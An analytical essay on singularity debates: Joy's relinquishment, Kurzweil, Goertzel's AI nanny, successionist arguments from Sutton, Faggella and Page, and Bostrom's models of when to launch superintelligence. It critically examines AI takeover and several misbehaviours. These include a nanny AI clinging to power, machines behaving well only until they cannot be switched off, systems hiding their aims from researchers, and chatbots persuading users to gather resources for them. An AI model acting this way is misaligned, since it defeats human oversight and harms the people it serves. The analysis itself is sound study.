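The philosopher Max More called relinquishment both unworkable and "ethically appalling" in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published by the Extropy Institute, the extropians' think tank he had co-founded. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them medicine, wealth and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. If only the careful countries held back, they would be disarming themselves. More therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster while working on defences.

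More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a small sacrifice protects against an enormous loss. He thought Joy had set the odds unfairly, because relinquishment had almost no chance of working and required a very large sacrifice. People were already dying one by one of old age, which he called a "serial extinction". Those deaths are a real loss, but calling them an extinction obscures the fact that other people go on living and new ones are born.

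More also said that he would reject relinquishment even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". Evidence about whether treaties work therefore could not settle his disagreement with Joy, but it might settle Kurzweil's disagreement with Joy, since Kurzweil argued that a broad ban would make disaster more likely.

### Why Kurzweil both pursues and accepts the singularity

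Kurzweil's case for pursuing the singularity is that it will be good on balance and that more people will die if it is delayed. He also thinks nobody can prevent it, which is a reason to accept it. In CIO's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he said that the three technologies "cannot be stopped" and that the world was in a race to develop defences and had no alternative.

The two attitudes are in tension. If nobody can stop a technology, a ban cannot deprive anyone of its benefits, so there is no need to argue that a ban would be cruel. Kurzweil's position makes sense if he means that a technology cannot be stopped everywhere for good. A country can still slow its own research, but in his view it would lose treatments and defences without preventing the danger. He accepts that the singularity will come but wants to influence who gets there first and how well prepared they are.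 He told Congress that the government should spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defensive technology.

Kurzweil's position has changed little since. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He did not sign. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) objected that the threshold was too vague, that those who paused might fall far behind those who did not, and that more tailored measures could deal with the dangers without delaying medicine and energy research. This repeats his argument for fine-grained relinquishment, though he did not describe the measures.

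Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, defines the singularity as a merger. In a passage quoted in the Human Life Review, people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and gain millions of times the computing power of their biological brains. He told Science Friday, a radio programme, that he had predicted in 1999 that machines would be able to do anything a human can by 2029. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a brain-computer link that needs no surgery, Oreskovic reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026). That November, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that machines that use language are a way for people to expand who they are, and that such expansion is "the definition of humans".

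A merger would answer many of Joy's fears about robots if it happened in time and left something human in charge. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in the same article that someone who changes too much may become a different person. Goertzel's friend Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, has argued that the human part of a combined mind would soon be negligible, since even a grain of sand could in principle compute far more than all human brains together. AI has also advanced much faster than brain implants, and if that continues, superintelligent machines will exist before the merger Kurzweil expects is possible.

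### Goertzel's AI nanny

Goertzel found both Joy's remedy and Kurzweil's wanting. If the United States gave up AI and nanotechnology, he expected China and Russia to treat it as an opportunity. He also thought government agencies were too slow to enforce even fine-grained relinquishment. His alternative was an AI that would protect people from their own technology "while we figure out" how to launch a good singularity. He argued from five premises:

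1. Nobody can in practice halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. An AI nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would very probably start a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

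In a journal paper the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel presented the nanny as an example of disinclination, one of Chalmers's defeaters, because it would enforce a decision not to create superintelligence. He also considered a nanny that would prevent the singularity forever, which the fifth premise rules out.

The 2011 essay gives the specification. The nanny would have:

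- general intelligence about as far above humans as humans are above apes;
- access to powerful surveillance systems, online and in the physical world, everywhere;
- control of a huge number of robots, and connections to factories, buildings and vehicles;
- explicit goals, and a way of choosing whatever actions it calculates will best serve them;
- a strong inhibition against changing those goals;
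- a strong inhibition against changing its own intelligence quickly;
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods;
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand;
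- a duty to consider suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misunderstood its goals.

The nanny would be far more intelligent than any person, but unlike Good's ultraintelligent machine, it would not set off an intelligence explosion, because its self-improvement would be limited. At the end of its term, it would hand power to a successor machine, and people would have up to 200 years to learn how to make that successor safe.

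### Would the nanny be any easier to make safe?

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, argued that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. If so, building a nanny first would save no time, because people who could build one could build a friendly superintelligence instead.

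Goertzel thought this underrated the difficulty of superintelligence. He argued that the hardest part of Friendly AI is keeping goals intact through repeated redesign, and the nanny would hardly redesign itself. He also thought engineers could manage its goals if they built it with explicitly written goals, as he favoured, but he admitted that this might be harder if the machine copied the human brain and its designers poorly understood how it worked.

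The answer deals with only half of the problem. Keeping goals stable is easier in a machine that changes slowly, but the goals must be right in the first place, and a mistake would last up to two centuries. The nanny would have to know what counts as involuntary death and what billions of people would oppose if they were told about it. It would face the difficulty Yudkowsky saw in Hibbard's happiness-seeking machine, and it would also control the world's robots. The most capable AI systems in 2026 are neural networks whose workings engineers only partly understand, so they are closer to Goertzel's harder case.

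Goertzel called misinterpretation a tough problem without a perfect solution. The nanny's duty to listen to criticism was meant to help, though he granted that the nanny might misread that duty too. He wanted its makers to gain experience with it before giving it much power. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the nanny took control, when nobody could undo it. He asked critics to show him a realistic alternative that was less bad.

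### Who would control it, and would it step down?

The nanny would concentrate more power in one place than any government has ever held. Goertzel thought one group could impose it on everyone else, or the most powerful governments could install it by cooperating more closely than they do now. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders understood the danger. But that would also make it easier for them to agree on a ban, which weakens his first premise. A ban would still require governments to keep cooperating for as long as it lasted, whereas they would have to agree to the nanny only once, which would be an advantage if it worked but disastrous if it didn't.

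The AI nanny's builders might also secretly instruct it to obey only them. Goertzel answered that rivals who suspected this would probably capture and torture the builders to get the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would make such a trick less likely. The threat of torture might deter the builders beforehand, but once the nanny was running, it could protect them from those rivals. Openness is the better safeguard, but it is hard to combine with a project that governments might see as a way to rule the world.

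Critics also asked why the AI nanny would give up power. Goertzel replied that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to grow greedy. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power whatever their goals. Goertzel thought this applied mainly to systems competing with others of similar strength, and the nanny would have no such competitors.

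However, a machine could hold on to power even without greed or rivals. The nanny's goals include ending disease and preventing threats, and it could pursue both better while in charge. It would step down on time only if its makers gave that duty enough weight against its other goals and it did not classify its successor as a threat. Goertzel's plan also allows for extensions. If people still had no safe way to launch a singularity after 200 years, he suggested restarting the nanny for another couple of centuries. If they found one after 20 years, they would have to wait out the remaining 180, which he thought tolerable because nobody would be dying in the meantime.

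### What the proposals asked for, and what people did

Under Joy's plan, researchers would have abandoned their most dangerous projects and reported colleagues who did not. Governments would have negotiated treaties and opened private companies to inspectors. No government gave up genetic engineering, nanotechnology or robotics, and the United States began a national programme to fund nanotechnology the same year. Joy spoke at the Aspen Institute and asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take up the subject. He kept working to make software more reliable, but wrote that he would be obliged to stop if he came to believe this work made the world more dangerous.

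More limited kinds of restraint had more success. Nanotechnologists had the Foresight guidelines, though these are voluntary. In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil together criticized the US government in the New York Times for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They agreed that this particular information was too dangerous to release, but it was already public.

Under Goertzel's plan, researchers would have worked on the nanny in an open international project, and then on the theory of a safe superintelligence. Governments would have connected the nanny to their surveillance systems and submitted to it. Nobody has tried to build one. Goertzel disliked the idea himself and had described his essay as a "call to brains", meant to get people thinking. By February 2012 he was again arguing for a middle course. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and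 Pitt (2012) doubted that any method could guarantee a friendly AI, but denied that the only options were therefore to throttle development or plunge recklessly ahead.

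## Accepting machines as humanity's successors

The successor view is that it can be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Joy wanted to prevent this, Goertzel wanted to postpone it, and Kurzweil hoped that people would merge with the machines. Some who hold the successor view expect humans to live on beside the machines, while others would accept human extinction.

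People who accept machines as humanity's successors often make three claims together: that machines will replace humans, that resisting this is futile or harmful, and that the replacement would be good. A person can accept some of these claims without the others. In Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), for example, an employee of a large AI company says that people can no longer stop superintelligence and that it will end up ruling them, but adds that this is "not my preferred outcome".

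### From mind children to a worthy successor

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the view its best-known image by describing intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. In *Mind children*, Moravec (1988) argued that advancing technology and economic competition would inevitably produce machines far more intelligent than people within decades. In a 1995 Wired interview archived by Elon University, he said that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) described machines that "share our goals and values" as "children of our minds". Shared values are a large assumption, because machines could develop from human work without sharing human values.

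Hugo de Garis doubted that the human part of a merged mind would matter much, and he expected a war over whether to build godlike machines. In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, he divides people into Cosmists, who want to build the machines, and Terrans, who would fight to stop them. De Garis feared the result but sided with the Cosmists.

Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 2025, has made the case for accepting machines as successors in a series of talks. His abstract for *The future of AI* describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", which people should embrace with courage and pride. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he thinks the step is so large because living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people understand what they design and can change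 it at will. That is not yet true of neural networks, which in this respect are closer to offspring than to designed objects.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks only some machines would deserve to take over. He wants a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. His two main criteria are that the machine is conscious and that it has what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing itself and creating new kinds of ability and experience. He also uses the term "potentia" for the range of powers through which life survives and grows. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Shapiro, a former believer, understands potentia as something like "the spark of life". Faggella held a symposium on worthy successors in New York in September 2025. According to Vox's *The people who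 actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

The writer Émile Torres (2026) warns in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the usual name for this view covers only part of the subject, because many people in Silicon Valley want the successors to be transformed humans, such as minds copied into computers, and object to being replaced by separate machines. Some of them also want ordinary humans to continue. Torres finds coexistence implausible, because beings who ran the world would have no use for humans who took up resources. But that depends on what those beings valued, and people who hope for coexistence do not want extinction, even if their hope is implausible.

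### Will machines replace humans?

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument:

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

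He concludes that either AI or humans augmented with AI will inevitably take over. Moravec's point about competition helps explain the fourth step. If machines do a job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps employing people will lose business to one that does not. Armies and governments face similar pressure, so power could pass to machines without anyone wanting it to.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because people can ban one technology without agreeing on how to run the world, and hostile states have signed treaties against particular weapons. The fourth step is also doubtful as a general rule, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. It is more convincing if the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between humans and other animals, but even then a superintelligence that wanted people to govern themselves could leave them in charge.

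The conclusion is also modest. If augmented humans took over, they might be people alive today or their children. Sutton gives no date, so someone could accept the whole argument and still support delaying succession by a century. Patel agreed with all four steps but replied that succession could take many forms, some much worse than others.

### Is resistance futile or harmful?

Sutton also doubts that people have much control to lose. He told Patel that most of humanity has no say over nuclear weapons or the conduct of states, and his interview with Faggella, *Richard Sutton*, is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". But even a dictatorship depends on people to grow its food and serve in its army, which limits how badly it can treat all of them. A superintelligence with enough robots would not depend on anyone, so it would not face that limit.

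Sutton argues that resistance does harm because groups will fight if each insists that the future must go its way. He would rather people concentrated on their own lives and families. He thinks fear leads to central control of AI, and he prefers decentralized cooperation. Yet handing the world to machines would also impose one future on everybody. Patel compared Sutton's openness to change with that of a Russian in the 1900s who disliked the tsar, but who would still have been wise to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries had in mind.

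In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans would have to attack before the machines became too powerful to defeat, and the Cosmists, expecting this, would arm themselves early. He thought a war fought with late 21st-century weapons could kill billions of people. That is a reason to avoid the war, but it does not support the Cosmists' position, because they could prevent the war by not building the machines.

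Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, similarly hypothesizes that a small group trying to hand power to AI would be acting against the wishes of almost everyone else, some of whom might resist. Torres personally supports only debate and persuasion.

### Would machines carry more of what matters?

Even if succession is inevitable, it does not follow that people should welcome it. Nobody has a duty to be proud of an earthquake. The claim that succession would be good therefore needs support of its own, and Faggella offers some with an image of a flame and a torch. As Vox reports it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

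1. Consciousness, and the moral value that comes with it, is the most precious thing in the universe.
2. Humanity is only the torch that carries this flame at present.
3. Machines could carry it much further, and could have forms of bliss and value that people cannot imagine.
4. People should therefore let them.

Sutton reasons similarly, but about what is interesting rather than about consciousness. A Wall Street Journal writer asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes passages from the resulting essay in which Sutton answers that nothing is sacred about human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. He says that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK".

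Vox's writer objects that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is close to a person-affecting view, in which only the interests of people who already exist matter. On that view, the bliss of future machines cannot make up for the deaths of living people. Faggella's argument is much stronger for those who hold an impersonal view, in which the interests of everyone who might exist later matter too.

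But even on an impersonal view, the fourth step follows only if humans and machines cannot both flourish. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if people kept only the Solar System, the machines would lose at most one star in 100 billion. Forethought, a research organization, suggests a similar deal, in which present human values govern the nearby region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. The flame argument therefore gives little reason to get rid of humans, though it is a reason to create good machine minds.

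### Is it a prejudice to favour humans?

Others argue that it is unfair to put humans first. The best-known example is a dispute between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that Page had predicted in a 2015 conversation that AI would bring utopia. Musk thought Page was ignoring the risks, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital beings (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk was not a neutral witness, but the physicist Max Tegmark had described Page's position in similar terms in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In the lines that Slashdot quotes, Page calls digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and says that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds.

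The charge draws on animal ethics. Philosophers who oppose speciesism argue that it is wrong to give a being's suffering less weight merely because of its species, just as it is wrong to do so because of race or sex. Whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon seems equally irrelevant. If a machine can suffer as a human does, its suffering should therefore count as much.

That is a strong argument for treating conscious machines well, but it doesn't support replacing humans, whose interests would count equally. People can oppose cruelty to cattle without wanting cattle to replace humans. To get from equality to replacement, Page needs the further idea that the best minds should win, which ranks beings by ability. Faggella also ranks them, describing a kind "above man as man is above rodents" (quoted in Kulveit, 2025, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*). If more capable beings had a right to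 displace less capable ones, that right would also apply among humans, which few people would accept. Faggella could answer that he ranks minds by how much they can experience, but this is the flame argument again, and the charge of prejudice adds nothing to it.

People can also favour their own without despising others. A mother who feeds her own child first does not have to believe that other children matter less, though it would be wrong for her to harm them to give hers an advantage.

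Musk's position has become less clear. In 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 5 October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean he was ready to replace humans with machines. The post does not mention what would happen to humans. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk still has concerns about AI safety.

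### Nobody has asked the living

The researcher Jan Kulveit argues that succession would be illegitimate even if its supporters were right about machine minds, because most people want their children to inherit the future, which leaves force and trickery as the main ways to bring succession about. Torres says that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by AI or other digital beings. Torres cites no survey, and the guests at Faggella's symposium are exceptions, but it would be surprising if most people were in favour.

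Sutton accepts part of the objection. He told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary. He also said that children always develop values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. Parents cannot veto those values, so perhaps humanity should not expect a veto over its machines. However, children do not usually threaten their parents' lives, and they are born whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. It is also hard to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable, because people have not agreed to something if they could not refuse it.

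Kulveit leaves open the possibility of a future handover to machines. A much wiser humanity might choose one after long reflection, which he would view very differently from a handover that competition forces on people now. He thinks successionists often defend the mild claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that whatever succession is coming will be good.

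### The successors might be empty, and nobody could check

If the machines were not conscious, humanity would have no successor able to experience anything. The astronomer Martin Rees supports succession only by conscious machines in *Martin Rees: If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast. One researcher at the New York symposium was less demanding. He told Vox's writer that it was fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. But AIs could preserve human writing, as a library does, without being conscious of any of it.

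Conscious machines might still care about nothing that people value. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes a "Shakespeare test", which a future civilization passes if it could still appreciate the plays. In a civilization that failed, relationships between parents and children, or between lovers and enemies, would have changed beyond recognition.

Forethought gives three replies to the worry that AIs pursuing the good might create an alien world. The future may well be far from ideal under human control too, so the AIs need only do better than that. Human values will change greatly over long periods anyway. And on many philosophical views, what is objectively good is also what people would want if they could reflect perfectly. These replies are reasonable if the AIs really are pursuing the good, but Yudkowsky gave up that assumption.

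Faggella's criteria are meant to exclude bad successors, but people would have to apply them before giving up power. There is no accepted test for consciousness. A system trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any, so what it says about its feelings is poor evidence. Engineers could observe whether a machine keeps developing itself, but a machine that filled space with paperclips might do that too. A machine might also behave well only until people could no longer switch it off.

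Kulveit adds that AI may become persuasive much faster than it becomes wise. Some versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had already convinced users to give them resources and campaign for their rights. A much more capable machine could make an excellent case for its own worthiness.

A successionist can reply that nobody can check future humans in advance either. Patel agreed that kinship is no guarantee, since the Nazis were human too, but he took this as a reason for caution with any powerful successor. Human generations also overlap for decades and share power gradually, so one generation can correct some of the next one's mistakes, whereas a complete handover to a superintelligence might happen only once.

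### Would giving machines human values be slavery?

The philosopher Alva Noë objected to a natural answer to all these worries, which is to give the machines good values first. He doubted that the singularity would happen, but argued in his 2015 essay for WNYC, *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'*, that giving machines our values would be monstrous if it did. If machines cannot have values, he argued, people who talk of giving them ours are only discussing safe appliances. If machines can have values, they also have needs and interests and are persons like us, so calling for our values to be imposed on them is advocating slavery.

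The dilemma leaves out machines that have goals but no feelings. A chess program plays to win, but it feels nothing if someone changes it to play for a draw. A far more intelligent system might also have goals without feelings, although nobody yet knows how to tell.

Even if the machine is a person, giving it values differs from enslaving it, because a slaveholder overrides a will that already exists, whereas the maker of a new mind has to choose its starting values or leave them to chance. Parents are in a similar position. Musk compared superintelligence to a "very smart child" in his 2026 testimony. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports his view that parents cannot control such a child once it grows up, but can instil honesty and integrity. Patel made a similar argument to Sutton. When Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, Patel said he thought not, but that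 parents educate their children anyway.

The comparison with parents does not justify everything an AI company might do. Parents are supposed to raise children for the children's own good and then let them go. A company might instead build a mind to enjoy serving its customers, which is disturbing partly because such a mind would never complain. Sutton asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Noë's charge is therefore a stronger objection to permanent servitude than to teaching a machine honesty.

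In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) calls the comparison with emancipation "powerful but perilous", because it may trivialize the struggle for human rights and overlook the difference between feeling something and simulating it. He thinks states could give AI systems legal personality but should not do so now. If building obedient superintelligent persons would be slavery, the simplest way to avoid it is not to build them, so the charge of slavery is no reason to give them control of the world.

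### What successionists would work on

Most AI companies say they want people to stay in control, and in November 2026 OpenAI's leaders said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control. Around the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he or his company supports a handover to AI, though Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, is unconvinced. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Supporting a handover doesn't necessarily make someone a successionist, because a person can want AI to rule for the benefit of humans. Qureshi reports that the writer Jasmine Sun is troubled that prominent people disagree about whether humans should stay in control, because this makes it hard to make progress on safety policy.

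Successionists reject lasting human control as a goal. They want research to establish which physical systems are conscious, what makes their experiences good or bad, and how to recognize a mind worth trusting with the future. Faggella has pursued these questions by holding symposia and interviewing scientists and AI researchers. Sutton's version of successionism gives less reason to study them first, because he expects succession in any case. He encourages people to think positively about it and works on AI that learns from its own experience.

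In Faggella's version, only a worthy machine should take over, so building a superintelligence before anyone can recognize worthiness risks handing the universe to an unworthy one. People would have to keep enough control to reject such a machine for as long as the research on worthiness took. Critics of his view could welcome this consequence.

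## Bostrom's two calculations of how long to wait

How long people should wait before building a superintelligence depends partly on whose interests count. In the person-affecting view, only people who already exist count, while in the impersonal view, everyone who might exist later counts too. The two views differ most over extinction. If everyone died tomorrow, the loss in the person-affecting view would be about eight billion lives cut short, and in the impersonal view it would also include every life that could have followed.

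Nick Bostrom has calculated how long a delay people should accept for the sake of safety. In 2003 he took the impersonal view and concluded that even millions of years could be worth it. In 2026 he took the person-affecting view and calculated waits that were typically shorter than ten years.

### Why the impersonal view puts safety first

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives never come to exist because people have not yet settled space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. He assumed that advanced computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that running a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each lived for a century, every century of delay would prevent 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. If computers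 cannot host minds and ten billion biological humans would live around each star instead, delay would still prevent more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom nevertheless put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the resources would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of what the future could hold, about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain. If the resources last longer, one point is worth an even longer delay. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

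The conclusion depends on giving future lives the same weight as present ones and on expecting the future to be very long. The enormous number of lives doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the benefit of safety. The conclusion also doesn't support a permanent ban on superintelligence if settling space requires superintelligence. Such a ban could then itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently limit humanity's potential.

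In a short section of the 2003 paper, Bostrom had already argued that people with a person-affecting view have a reason to want technology to advance faster. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he compared to the toll of poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some of those people would live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, perhaps because of a singularity, if the technology arrived before they died. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Bostrom did not publish a detailed calculation of that trade-off until 2026.

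### The surgery analogy and the 97% limit

That calculation appears in Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). It partly answers Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligence and warn that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die each day, mostly from ageing and disease, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to find treatments for both.

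Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who will soon die without it. He thinks this comparison is more accurate than Russian roulette, which some critics use. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, the patient will gain many years of better health. The patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first.

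His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, life expectancy is 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

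(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

To make the rule general, let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. With a constant death rate m, life expectancy is 1/m. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, so the limit on risk is

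x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The limit depends heavily on how much medicine improves. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life also became twice as good.

The rule doesn't determine when to launch. A patient who would accept surgery with a 90% risk rather than go without it should still wait a year if waiting would reduce the risk to 10%.

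### When waiting stops being worth it

Suppose safety research reduces the risk p at a continuous rate λ per year, so that in a short time it removes a fraction λ of whatever risk remains. A slightly longer wait makes the launch safer, and people also live through the extra time. But people die at the rate m₀ while they wait, and each loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. The benefits and costs of waiting balance when

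λp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p).

The term m₁ stands for the extra time itself, as a fraction of the long life to come. Solving for p gives the level of risk at which to launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ).

An appendix to the paper reaches the same result by writing life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finding its maximum. If the risk starts at p₀, the best wait is (1/λ) × ln(p₀/p), or zero if the risk is already low enough. With death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 50%, the results are:

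| Rate of safety progress (λ) | Launch once risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None |
| 0.1 | 19% | About 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | About 4.8 years |

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* use yearly percentage cuts in risk instead of continuous rates. A 50% yearly cut is therefore larger than a continuous rate of 0.5, which removes only about 39% of the risk in a year. For yearly cuts of 1%, 10% and 50%, the published waits of 0, 9.4 and 3.9 years agree with the formula. A reader who programmed the model found one misprint. The wait for a starting risk of 95% and a yearly cut of 1% should be about 31.4 years, not 14.3.

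Waits are short when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and also when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. With a starting risk of 50%, the longest possible wait is about 9.6 years, when λ is close to 0.08.

Once the new lifespan is long, its exact length has little effect on the best wait. At a rate of 0.1, raising it from 1,400 years to unlimited shortens the wait only from 9.5 years to 9.2. But if a successful launch added just 20 years of life, the best wait would be about 20 years.

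The same reasoning works for the impersonal view if an individual's yearly chance of dying is replaced by h, the share of humanity's future lost, on average, with each year of delay. People should then launch when the risk falls to h/(h + λ). If war, disease and other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year (an invented figure), then with λ at 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, people should wait about 39 years, until the risk is 1%. If there were no other dangers and each year of delay lost only a billionth of the future, they should wait about 177 years, until the risk is one in 100 million.

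The two views therefore lead to different waits mainly because an average person is in far more danger than humanity is. In Bostrom's model, that person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Someone who thought humanity had the same yearly chance of destroying itself would want to launch as early on the impersonal view as on the other.

Both calculations need a starting risk and a rate of progress, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either. Estimates of the risk range from a few percent to near certainty. The model also assumes that research keeps reducing the risk, but researchers might make no progress for decades and then suddenly solve the problem.

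### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom next added a pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit just because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the limit rises to about 72%.

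He also allowed for the possibility that each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many. Few people, for example, would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. The table shows the best waiting times for a starting risk of 50%, with each row adding an assumption to the row above.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
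| Life expectancy only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good afterwards | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The changes matter most when progress is slow. In the last row, the risk at launch is 48%, 21% or 4%, depending on the rate of progress. In the middle case, then, even a fairly cautious person would accept about a one in five chance of extinction.

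Making life after launch better has a limited effect on how long to wait. Once that life is good enough, people mainly care about reaching it, and either a failed launch or a long wait could prevent that. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling 10% a year, people should not launch immediately if the current risk is above about 34%, however good life after launch would be.

Discounting future benefits can lengthen or shorten the wait. If life after the launch would only be longer, most of the benefit lies in the distant future, so an impatient person gives it less weight and waits for more safety. If life would also be much better, the benefit begins straight after the launch, so an impatient person wants to launch sooner.

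### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's earlier models assume that developers could launch at any time and that safety improves at a steady rate. His later models separate the time before a system is ready to launch from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety to improve quickly early in the pause, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work, and then more slowly as the easiest improvements run out.

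In one scenario, the system is five years away, and researchers cut the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system arrives, they cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. If people could also speed up development, the best choice in this model would be to skip the first five years and still pause for 1.3 years.

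Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to develop the capability quickly and then be ready to slow down before full deployment. It is a managing position with an element of pursuing, because moving quickly in the first stage brings researchers sooner to the period when they can learn most.

With Bostrom's numbers, skipping the five years raises the risk at launch from about 20% to about 26%. On the impersonal view, by the trade-off he gave in 2003, avoiding those six percentage points would justify a delay of about 60 million years.

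The strategy also assumes that the burst of safety progress will happen, and it would fail if the system hid its aims from the researchers studying it. Developers might also have no time to pause. Bostrom says that the leading AI developers are only a few months apart, so a leader that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead. He suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a limited period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

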